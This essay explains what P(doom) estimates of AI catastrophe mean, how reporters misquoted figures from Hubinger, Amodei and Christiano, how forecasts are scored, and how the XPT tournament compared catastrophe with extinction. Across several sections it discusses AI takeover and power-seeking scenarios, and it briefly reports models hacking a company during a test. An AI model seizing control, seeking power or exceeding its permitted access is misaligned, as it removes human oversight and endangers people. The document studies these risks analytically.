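# P(doom) estimates: separating extinction from lesser harms, and why the numbers are hard to test

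## What a P(doom) estimate states and how forecasts are scored

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential disaster. Some people mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Estimates include 0% from the investor Marc Andreessen (Cosmos Institute, *Not Even Wrong*) and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). People mostly quote these numbers without enough detail to show which event they refer to.

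On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and warned on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied the same day that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote in a post included in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He gave a more detailed estimate than usual, putting his own figure at ">10% within the next decade".

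### The five parts of an estimate

A complete estimate includes an outcome, a cause, a deadline, any conditions and a probability. Hubinger defines his outcome about as precisely as anyone making these estimates does. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he still credited Hubinger with naming it clearly.

Hubinger gave AI as the cause and said his worry was superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which might arise once AI systems build smarter versions of themselves. He called the risk from present models "low", as the British radio station Gaydio reported. He did not explain how a superintelligent system would kill everyone, as the news site GDN Online pointed out. The deadline is ten years from the post, so September 2036. The probability is only a lower bound, since 11% and 60% both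 satisfy ">10%".

Hubinger attached no conditions. Read literally, then, his figure has to cover futures in which governments halt the technology as well as futures in which nobody does, and also those in which superintelligence never arrives. A conditional forecast, which assumes that something else happens first, can be a very different number. Suppose AI can kill everyone by 2036 only if superintelligence exists by then. In that case

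P(extinction by 2036) = P(superintelligence by 2036) × P(extinction by 2036, given superintelligence by 2036)

Two people can have the same P(doom) but disagree about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 20% likely, and extinction 50% likely if it comes, has a P(doom) of 10%. So does someone who thinks superintelligence is 80% likely and extinction 12.5% likely if it comes. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several readings of the term. Some have deadlines of five to ten years and others of 80 to 200, and some are conditional on superintelligence and others on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in every area). King recommends dropping the term and stating which event is meant.

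The table compares Hubinger's statement with four others taken from Axios, including from *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). AI is the cause in every row.

| Speaker | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | death of all humans | within ten years | none stated | above 10% |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | death of all humans | end of the decade | none stated | none ("could") |
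| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | "the next few years" | none stated | none ("could") |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | none stated | 25% |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | permanent loss of control | none stated | superintelligence without more robust alignment | none ("I expect") |

The wording alone doesn't show whether Amodei's 25% is more alarming than Hubinger's 10%. Amodei's figure is for things going really badly, which could happen with everyone still alive, and it has no end date.

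### How "the next decade" became "by 2030"

Coxon and Hubinger gave different deadlines. Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" but gave no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability over a ten-year window. Hubinger opened by agreeing with Coxon, which made the two claims easy to confuse, and several journalists confused them. SiliconANGLE presented Hubinger's post as reaffirming the end-of-decade claim. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline in the headline and attributed the result to Coxon, though the body of the article is correct. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's sentence exactly but a few lines later restated it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". Other articles, including Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all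 humans'*, kept the ten-year window.

The slip matters because it squeezes the same probability into less than half the time. As a yardstick, take a constant yearly risk *h*. The chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times, so a total risk of 10% means

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T* = 0.10, which gives *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/*T*)

With *T* = 10, the yearly risk is about 1.05%. The period from September 2026 to the end of 2030 is 4.3 years, which gives a yearly risk of 2.4%. If "by 2030" means before the year begins, only 3.3 years remain and the yearly risk is 3.1%. The misquotation multiplies the implied yearly risk by between 2.3 and 3. A steady 1.05% a year adds up to only 4.4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger did not say how he would spread the risk over the ten years, but he probably does not think it is steady. He called today's models low-risk and worried about systems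 that do not exist yet, which suggests a risk that starts small and grows. In that case, the risk before 2030 would be even lower.

The same arithmetic shows that similar-looking estimates can imply different annual risks. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose neural network research underlies modern AI, has given a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades, according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*. Axios printed his range next to Hubinger's number but left out the time period. At a constant rate, even the top of Hinton's range is about 0.74% a year, below the 1.05% implied by Hubinger's minimum.

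### From a forum comment to the evening news

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and, increasingly, in AI risk. Tyler, a sceptic, was writing about the end of the world in general. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suspected attention-seeking and good marketing. Seventeen years later, critics explained Hubinger's post in much the same way.

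For over a decade the term was a half-joking shorthand among LessWrong readers and AI researchers. It spread after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and well-known scientists began to warn about AI in public. That May, the business magazine Fortune put such a figure in a headline, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023). The figure was for an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Shendruk recalls that by December the New York Times had called p(doom) a "morbid new statistic". King's essay appeared a few weeks later, and one of King's complaints in it was that a high p(doom) had become a sign of group membership.

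The audience was much larger in September 2026. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, by Axios' count. The British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter to Andy Burnham calling for a multinational treaty on AI. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream". He was unsure why this particular post had drawn such a strong reaction, but suspected the timing, because in July OpenAI had disclosed that its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Lambert similarly guesses that people had been issuing warnings for years and conditions were finally right for one to catch on.

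### What kind of probability this is

P(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something on the evidence they have. Many of those new readers presumably took "10%" as a count of how often something happens, like a figure for road deaths. The FAQ entry *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that a p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom has followed in 20% of some set of past cases. Betting is one way to make such a number concrete. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow should regard 70p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains.

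Subjective probabilities must be consistent with one another. The probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 100%, and extinction by 2036 can't be likelier than extinction by 2050, since the later deadline includes the earlier one. The theory requires only this kind of consistency, which Cosmos Institute considers a problem because 5% and 95% can both be consistent estimates. Hinton himself told CNN, in a remark that Scribner quotes, that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

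Shendruk contrasts p(doom) with weather forecasts, which rest on physics and a long run of data, and calls p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign. She is right about the difference in evidence, but the two also differ in how easily they can be checked. Even a pure hunch about tomorrow's rain can be checked by tomorrow evening, and someone who guesses every day for a year builds up a track record.

### What Tetlock asked of a forecast

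The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent decades building such records for political and economic judgement. He found early on that pundits were hard to grade because they were vague. Harford gives the invented example of a pundit who says that Ruritania's economy may soon face a currency crisis. The pundit hasn't defined how large a fall in the currency counts as a crisis or when "soon" ends, and "may" leaves it unclear what would prove the forecast wrong. Tetlock's remedy was to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. A usable question might be whether the Ruritanian crown will lose at least a quarter of its value against the dollar, at the central bank's published rate, before 31 December. The forecaster answers with a probability from 0 to 100%.

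Before anyone forecasts, the organisers write criteria for deciding whether the event happened, and the later ruling is called the question's resolution. A question about rain, for example, needs to specify whether drizzle counts and which gauge will measure it. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament on questions of this type, run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Most questions closed within months, and volunteers could revise their probabilities as news came in. Harford remarks drily that "set a deadline and wait" is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans.

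### Grading the answers

The standard grade in these tournaments is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the day stays dry. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", which doubles all these figures, and published scores come in both versions.)

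Squaring the error may look like a technicality, but it is what keeps forecasters honest. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster really believes and *q* the one she reports. The score she should expect is

*p*(*q* − 1)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Her report has no effect on the last term. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when *q* = *p*, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If her true belief is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 90%, and 0.30 if she claims certainty. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some natural-looking rules lack it. If the organisers graded by the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it, her expected score would be 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for a false 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate.

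A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten, those she calls 70% likely about seven times in ten, and so on. Calibration is desirable, but two well-calibrated forecasters can differ in accuracy. Suppose it rains on ten of twenty days. Anna forecasts a 50% chance of rain every morning. Ben forecasts 90% on ten mornings, nine of which turn out wet, and 10% on the other ten, one of which does. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben's average Brier score is 0.09, better than Anna's 0.25, because his forecasts distinguished days when rain was likely from days when it was unlikely.

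Checking a forecaster's calibration also takes many questions. If she correctly gives each of a hundred independent events a 10% chance, about ten should happen, but chance could easily produce anywhere from about 5 to 16. A single event provides almost no evidence. If it rains after a 10% forecast, the forecaster may have been wrong, or it may have been the one day in ten when rain follows such a forecast.

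### Superforecasters and domain experts

After the first year of the IARPA tournament, Tetlock's team named the top 2% or so of its volunteers "superforecasters". They had day jobs and no particular expertise in most of what they forecast, and as a group they stayed accurate in the following years. The term now covers anyone with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts in such tournaments. Domain experts in a study of AI risk are people who work on AI or its dangers, as Hubinger does. Organisers recruit them for their knowledge of the subject, whether or not they have ever had a forecast graded.

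It is not clear whether specialists or superforecasters are more believable about extinction. Specialists have a poor reputation as forecasters, and Shendruk quotes a survey of thousands of AI researchers that includes this caveat about its own respondents. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, but Cosmos Institute objects that they earned it on short-run questions with plenty of precedents and frequent correction, and that good calibration on elections shows nothing about how well they can forecast an unprecedented event. The objection seems too strong to me as stated, since habits such as not overreacting to news could well carry over, but no one has measured how much they do. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people from the two groups and asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

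## Which outcomes count as doom

The organisers defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, so the question would resolve as "extinct" even if a few hundred people survived in a bunker. Many people who give a P(doom) have a wider set of disasters in mind, including some that would leave billions of people alive.

### Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes"

Samuel Marks of Anthropic joined the September 2026 exchange with a post saying that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted the sentence without the words in brackets, which made it a claim about extinction alone.

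Sebastian Benthall, who builds software for modelling large groups of interacting agents, objected to the phrase "or similarly bad outcomes". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, called it "grimly funny" and asked what could be similarly bad. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value of whatever is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that thing is. Extinction exposes every human life from some date onwards. But Geoffrey Hinton had just told the BBC that anyone curious about not being the apex intelligence should ask a chicken. Hinton was worried about domination, since humans control chickens but have not made them extinct. Benthall thinks domination is a separate risk that needs its own evidence, for example from the history of human groups dominating one another.

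He is right that the two need separate arguments, but his question about what could be as bad as extinction has an answer. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives three examples in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). In the first, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In the second, an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. In the third, extreme climate change permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support, without making humanity die out any sooner. In all three, the total welfare of everyone who will ever live falls massively. By this measure, most of the harm from extinction also comes from the good lives that never happen.

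Greaves points out that on some views in population ethics, it is no great loss if future people never exist. Someone who holds such a view could think a permanent tyranny far worse than extinction, and so rank the outcomes in Marks's sentence differently from Marks.

### Four ways to define an existential catastrophe

The usual name for the wider class is "existential catastrophe". Greaves sorts definitions of the term into four approaches, and the choice of approach affects which AI futures count.

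The simplest definition of existential catastrophe is extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe runs down, so the extinction has to be premature. It also would not be a disaster if our descendants evolved into a new species. Greaves therefore refines the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under this definition, if sentient machines replaced every human being and flourished, there would have been no existential catastrophe, even though Hubinger's prediction would have come true in full. Greaves still finds the definition too narrow, because it leaves out her three examples.

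Under a second approach, an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody could be sure at the time whether an event qualified, because a dictatorship that looks permanent may fall after ten years. The definition also produces odd false positives. Helping someone across the road would be an existential catastrophe if it changed who met whom and who was born, and so led to a world tyranny a century later.

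The third approach avoids this by using expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Slightly simplified, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E(*V*) − E(*V* given *C*) > *α* × [E(*V*) − E(*V* given *X*)]

where *V* is the value of the future, *X* is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and *α* is whatever we mean by "a large fraction". Suppose that the future is now worth 100 in expectation and that immediate extinction would make it worth 0. Then *C* qualifies if it pushes the expectation below 100 × (1 − *α*). Greaves suggests 90% for *α* but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. With 90%, the expectation has to fall below 10, and with 50% only below 50. Imagine a future in which AI systems run the world and people live comfortably but have no say, and give it a value of 30. It is an existential catastrophe on the 50%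 reading and not on the 90% one. A forecaster who thinks this future likely would have to change her estimate a great deal when she switched from one to the other, without having changed her mind about what will happen.

The words "given *C*" also need care. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. When everyone else finds out, the expected value of the future on their evidence collapses. Under the formula, the discovery would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather say that the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery was merely bad news about it. She proposes considering only what *C* would cause, not what it would be evidence for.

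Most of the literature takes the fourth approach and defines existential catastrophe by lost potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as either premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life "for desirable future development". Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves argues that if "potential" means the best future that is still possible, then a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown has destroyed none of it, though she thinks such a dictatorship plainly ought to count. She concludes that the workable reading of "potential" is expected value, as in the third approach, which makes the two approaches equivalent. She would add that the loss must be permanent.

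### Whether one star is enough

People who follow AI risk have argued at length over a case that is awkward for definitions based on potential. Suppose AI systems take control, leave humanity the solar system to live in peacefully, and keep everything else. Participants in the argument estimate that about four billion galaxies are within reach. One participant said this sounded like a good outcome, but by Bostrom's definition it looks like an existential catastrophe, because humanity has permanently lost nearly everything it could have become.

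The person who raised the case concluded that an optimist with a P(doom) of 10–20% could also put the probability of an existential catastrophe, in Bostrom's sense, at 90–98%. The two estimates are consistent if the optimist thinks AI will probably take over but leave humans somewhere pleasant to live.

Several people objected to counting this future as doom. Most of us judge the future from where we stand now, and missing out on galaxies that nobody owns is very different from being killed. The word "existential" also suggests a threat to existence, as in "existential war". A subtler objection is that Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes AI, so its potential is not lost if the machines do something worthwhile with the galaxies. Machines that left us a star might well have values we would partly share.

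Others thought the case too unlikely to matter, since an AI able to take the galaxies would hardly stop at the Sun. They may be right, but a definition should still cover the case, because people who disagree about the future need to mean the same thing by "doom". They can't if each side defines the word by what it expects to happen.

In an informal poll in the effective altruism movement, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future, as doom. The sample was tiny and self-selected, so it only suggests how people use the word. One respondent, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives, gave a 15% chance of mass loss of life and a 60% chance of disempowerment without mass loss of life. This person's P(doom) is 15% if disempowerment is excluded and 75% if it is included.

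### Thresholds for forecasting questions

Forecasting question writers count deaths, survivors or dollars because no judge could rule on whether "desirable future development" had ended. The studies in the following sections define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be about 820 million people. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also draw a line at around 10% of the population, but they count people affected rather than deaths and assume that the world can eventually recover. One of their examples is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50–100 million people, or roughly 3–6% of everyone alive, and so would not have met the studies' 10% death threshold.

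Global catastrophe and existential catastrophe overlap, but neither contains the other. A plague that kills 15% of humanity, after which the world rebuilds, is only a global catastrophe, while a permanent AI tyranny imposed without bloodshed is only an existential one. Extinction by 2100, however, would have to include a global catastrophe. About fifteen five-year periods remain before then. If no more than 10% of people died in any of them, at least 0.9^15, or 21%, of today's population (about 1.7 billion people) would remain, even with no births. A consistent forecaster therefore can't give extinction by 2100 a higher probability than a global catastrophe by then.

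Collapse is harder to pin down, because it could last fifty years or forever. The Forecasting Research Institute needed a permanent version for a later study, in which people worried about AI debated with sceptics. It defined "unrecoverable collapse" as either of two conditions, beginning before 2100 and continuing without a break for at least a million years:

- world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars
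- the human population stays below one million

The study counted either extinction or unrecoverable collapse as an existential catastrophe. One condition for collapse was a 99% fall in world GDP from its 2022 level of around $100 trillion.

One critic of the study, who takes AI takeover seriously, replied that this definition covers only about a quarter of the existential risk he attributes to takeover. He saw no reason for the economy to shrink afterward. Machines that can do all human work would probably make it grow enormously, and whoever was in charge would probably keep some humans around. In one of his scenarios, the AI systems kill billions of people while seizing power, then give the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, which is enough to support an enormous population. In another, they kill no one, but acquire legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning almost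 everything. Neither scenario meets the institute's criteria. If he thought an existential catastrophe from AI takeover was 40% likely, he would have to answer about 10% under the institute's definition.

The researchers largely accepted the point. They had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but could not find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of potential. Their more worried advisers also thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The critic suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. That question is closer to what people mean by losing control, but a judge would find it much harder to check than a population count.

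### Paul Christiano's several numbers

Paul Christiano, who led the language model alignment team at OpenAI and joined the company's board in September 2026, published separate probabilities for several bad outcomes in 2023. He looked mainly at the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. In his estimates, "most humans" means more than half.

| Outcome | Probability |
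|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die because of it | 11% |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die in another way, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Neither, but humanity irreversibly spoils its future in another way | 15% |
| **Any of these** | **46%** |

Christiano did not list the second row, but it follows from his 22% estimate for any takeover, by which he meant a world governed by AI systems that neither share our values nor care much about helping us. The first and third rows add up to a 20% chance that most humans die. The fourth row covers outcomes such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or humanity "driving ourselves crazy".

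His P(doom) could therefore be 46%, 22%, 20% or 11%, and none of these is strictly a probability of extinction. He gave no separate figure for the death of every human, and admitted that one part of his calculation blurred it with the death of most humans. He also warned readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures"; he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next.

Christiano wrote this down because people had misread figures he gave on the podcast Bankless. He had given a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and a 10–20% chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead. These are close to the 46% and the 11% in the table. From the same interview, Fortune (2023) took the lower figure for its headline, while TechRadar took the 50%. A widely read list from a month earlier had him at 10–20%, in a column with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest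 writers on AI risk, at over 90%. The list gave only one number per person, so it left out that Christiano thought a ruined future more than twice as likely as the death of most humans.

Christiano was less careful on 10 November 2026, when he gave the opening Hinton Lecture in Toronto. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misaligned AI would end his listeners' normal lives within a year, either because they were "dead or enslaved" or through collateral damage. In 2023 he had given the same figure for the death of most humans. Now it covered death, enslavement and disruption that a listener might survive in reasonable health, such as months without electricity. The chance of death included in the lecture's figure could be 15% or 2%, and readers can't tell from the quotation. In his statement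 on joining the board two months earlier, Christiano had kept death separate from loss of control. Axios reported that he wrote of a permanent loss of control, "If that happens then most people could die."

The deadline had moved closer. In 2023 he had counted from an invention that might be decades away, while in the lecture he was talking about the following year. His other figure from the lecture had changed less than it seems. He said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". In 2023 he had also put takeover at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. The two assumptions are not identical, but both involve much less caution than the scenario behind his 22%. Wilkins opens his article with the coin toss but drops the assumption, calls the takeover "world-ending" and adds a deadline of "the next year or so", which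 in the quotations applies only to the 20%.

*AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports the remark that drew the most headlines, in which Christiano told the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". The remark includes no percentage, and it doesn't imply a probability above 50%, because the most likely cause of death only has to be more likely than any other single cause. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for roughly a quarter of deaths there. If AI reduced the shares of all other causes proportionally, a lifetime risk of a little over 20% would be enough to put it first.

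### Dario Amodei's 25%

At a conference in Washington in September 2025, Jim VandeHei of Axios asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He did not divide the 25% between extinction and lesser harms.

These figures add up to 100% and leave no probability for a future that is merely disappointing. Either Amodei gives such futures almost no chance or, more likely, he was speaking loosely and sorting every future into one of two groups. Either way, the bad group probably includes much besides extinction.

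The first report, Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), already linked the number to extinction. It defined p(doom) as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". Amodei's quoted answer does not show that he accepted this definition. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean a mixture of threats to social systems, badly misused AI and existential risks, which fits his words better. Windows Central wrote of "a 25 percent chance of AI dooming us all".

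A year later, amid many articles about Hubinger's post, Axios quoted Amodei accurately but listed his words among statements that had echoed Hubinger's position for years. The list began with Hinton's 10–20% for extinction. Scribner used the vaguer phrase "a catastrophic outcome" and widened the figure to 10–25%. None of these articles says outright that Amodei gives extinction a 25% chance, but a hurried reader of the list could easily believe it. That reader might then conclude that Amodei is more worried about extinction than Hinton, which the quotation doesn't support.

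### One forecaster with six P(doom)s

Suppose a forecaster, Clara, lists everything she thinks AI might do by 2100 and gives each outcome a probability. The outcomes don't overlap, so the probabilities add up to 100%. Each column on the right of the table uses a different definition of doom and includes only the outcomes that meet it. "Collapse or extinction" is the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of existential catastrophe, and "lost potential" is Bostrom's.

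| What AI causes by 2100 | Clara's probability | Extinction | Collapse or extinction | Global catastrophe | Disempowerment | Lost potential | "Really bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | – | 3% | 3% |
| A sudden war leaves under a million people, who never recover | 1% | – | 1% | 1% | – | 1% | 1% |
| AI swiftly kills most people and permanently rules the hundreds of millions left | 4% | – | – | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
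| AI takes over bloodlessly and leaves humans the solar system | 10% | – | – | – | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A few people use AI to rule the rest permanently, without mass killing | 5% | – | – | – | – | 5% | 5% |
| A plague kills 15% of humanity within a year, and the world recovers | 6% | – | – | 6% | – | – | 6% |
| Decades of unemployment and unrest, then recovery | 11% | – | – | – | – | – | 11% |
| None of these | 60% | – | – | – | – | – | – |
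| **P(doom)** | | **3%** | **4%** | **14%** | **14%** | **23%** | **40%** |

Clara can honestly tell one interviewer 3% and another 40%. If she decides that life around one star isn't so bad, her 23% for lost potential drops to 13%. Her figures for global catastrophe and disempowerment are the most misleading, because both are 14% and so look like agreement. The only outcome they share is the takeover that kills most people, which accounts for 4 percentage points of each. Most of the other 10 points for global catastrophe come from a plague from which the world recovers, while the other 10 for disempowerment come from a takeover in which nobody dies.

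## How far estimates fall as the outcome gets worse

Clara is invented, but real forecasters have estimated the probability of several outcomes in her table. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the same people gave one probability for a global catastrophe caused by AI and another for extinction.

### Catastrophe and extinction in the XPT

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so her figure of 80 must be too low.) The experts came from several fields, and about thirty answered as specialists in AI. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in teams and wrote out their reasons. The organisers paid prizes for good arguments. Because forecasts for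 2100 can't be graded yet, they also rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

The table gives the median forecasts for AI. The last column divides the catastrophe figure by the extinction figure.

| Deadline | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
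|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 |
| 2030 | Domain experts | 0.35% | 0.02% | 17.5 |
| 2050 | Superforecasters | 0.73% | 0.03% | 24 |
| 2050 | Domain experts | 5% | 1.1% | 4.5 |
| 2100 | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| 2100 | Domain experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |

Both groups thought extinction was much less likely than a catastrophe, but the gap was narrower for later deadlines. This is partly because extinction could come years after a catastrophe begins. If a catastrophe began in 2029 and the last survivors died in 2035, it would count as both a catastrophe and an extinction for 2050, but only as a catastrophe for 2030. The forecasters may also have thought that someone could use the AI of the 2020s to kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps with a pathogen, but that nobody would have the technology to kill everyone until after 2030.

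In the forecasts for 2100, the two ratios are close. The experts' extinction figure is 7.9 times the superforecasters', and their catastrophe figure is 5.6 times as high. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from the smaller drop between catastrophe and extinction in the experts' figures. As far as medians can show, the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about how likely such a catastrophe would be to kill everyone.

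Superforecasters also thought a catastrophe caused by AI was more likely to end in extinction than one caused by nuclear weapons or pathogens. They considered nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction (0.074% against 0.38%). Their catastrophe estimate was 5.6 times their extinction estimate for AI, 54 times for nuclear weapons and 150 times for pathogens. Their ranking of dangers by likelihood of catastrophe therefore differs from their ranking by likelihood of extinction.

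The expert figures come from a small and unusual group. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, where AI risk is a common topic. All the forecasts predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

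### What a ratio of medians can hide

Dividing a group's median estimate for extinction by its median for catastrophe doesn't show how likely the group thought extinction would be if AI caused a catastrophe. The division gives 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, but the person in the middle on one question may be nowhere near the middle on the other. It would work for a single forecaster, since any extinction by 2100 would include a global catastrophe.

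| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction, given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Erin | 2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Femi | 20% | 0.4% | 2% |
| **Median** | **2%** | **0.4%** | **2%** |

The median extinction forecast is 20% of the median catastrophe forecast, but nobody in the group thinks a catastrophe would have anything close to a 20% chance of causing extinction. Erin and Femi think a catastrophe would almost certainly leave survivors, while Dev thinks it would almost certainly kill everyone. To find out what the typical forecaster believes, researchers have to divide each person's extinction forecast by their catastrophe forecast, then take the median of the results.

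One person's figures avoid the problem. Hadshar sets out an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities for the period to 2070:

- people become able to build AI systems that plan strategically and act on their plans, at a reasonable cost: 65%
- there are strong incentives to build and use them: 80%
- systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive: 40%
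- some systems in use then seek power in ways that do serious damage, say more than $1 trillion: 65%

The product, Carlsmith's probability of a trillion-dollar disaster of this kind, is about 14%. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe by the same date at 5%, which gives such a disaster a little over a one-in-three chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. This is a true conditional probability, but the condition is a dollar loss, and the outcome includes more than extinction.

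### Why some people might survive

Most of the arguments that XPT teams wrote down would lower the forecasts for both catastrophe and extinction. If advanced AI never arrives, or arrives without any motive to harm people, neither happens. A few arguments apply mainly to the step from catastrophe to extinction. Killing everyone would be very hard logistically. Millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to hunt them down. Humans would also defend themselves, which presumably gets easier to organise once an attack is obvious.

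Teams on the other side listed ways of killing people, including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, nanobots and attacks on supply chains. Several of these would be hard to use against people on an isolated island. Some teams also made the stronger argument that AI might make the Earth uninhabitable as a by-product of something else, for example by lowering temperatures or using up resources that people need. That would kill people in remote places too, without anyone having to find them.

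How far estimates fall therefore depends a lot on how capable the AI is. In an earlier survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, respondents gave the same 5% probability to superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100 and to its causing extinction by then. Rounding may have hidden a small difference, and these are again group figures. But the equal estimates make sense if respondents thought that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people could also handle the logistics of killing everyone else.

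The same disagreement came up in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate between eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts. By the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or unrecoverable collapse) by 2100, while the median worried participant gave 20%. One main dispute was whether it would remain difficult for an advanced AI to kill every living human.

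The organisers also asked about a much wider set of harms over the next thousand years: large falls in population, very low well-being, or extinction. The medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Between the wide question and the narrow one, the sceptics' figure falls by a factor of 250 and the worried group's by a factor of two. But the wide question also covers more than nine extra centuries, which matters for the sceptics because their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the worried group. Some of the sceptics' 250-fold drop therefore reflects how late they expected harm to come, and the published medians can't separate that from how severe they expected it to be.

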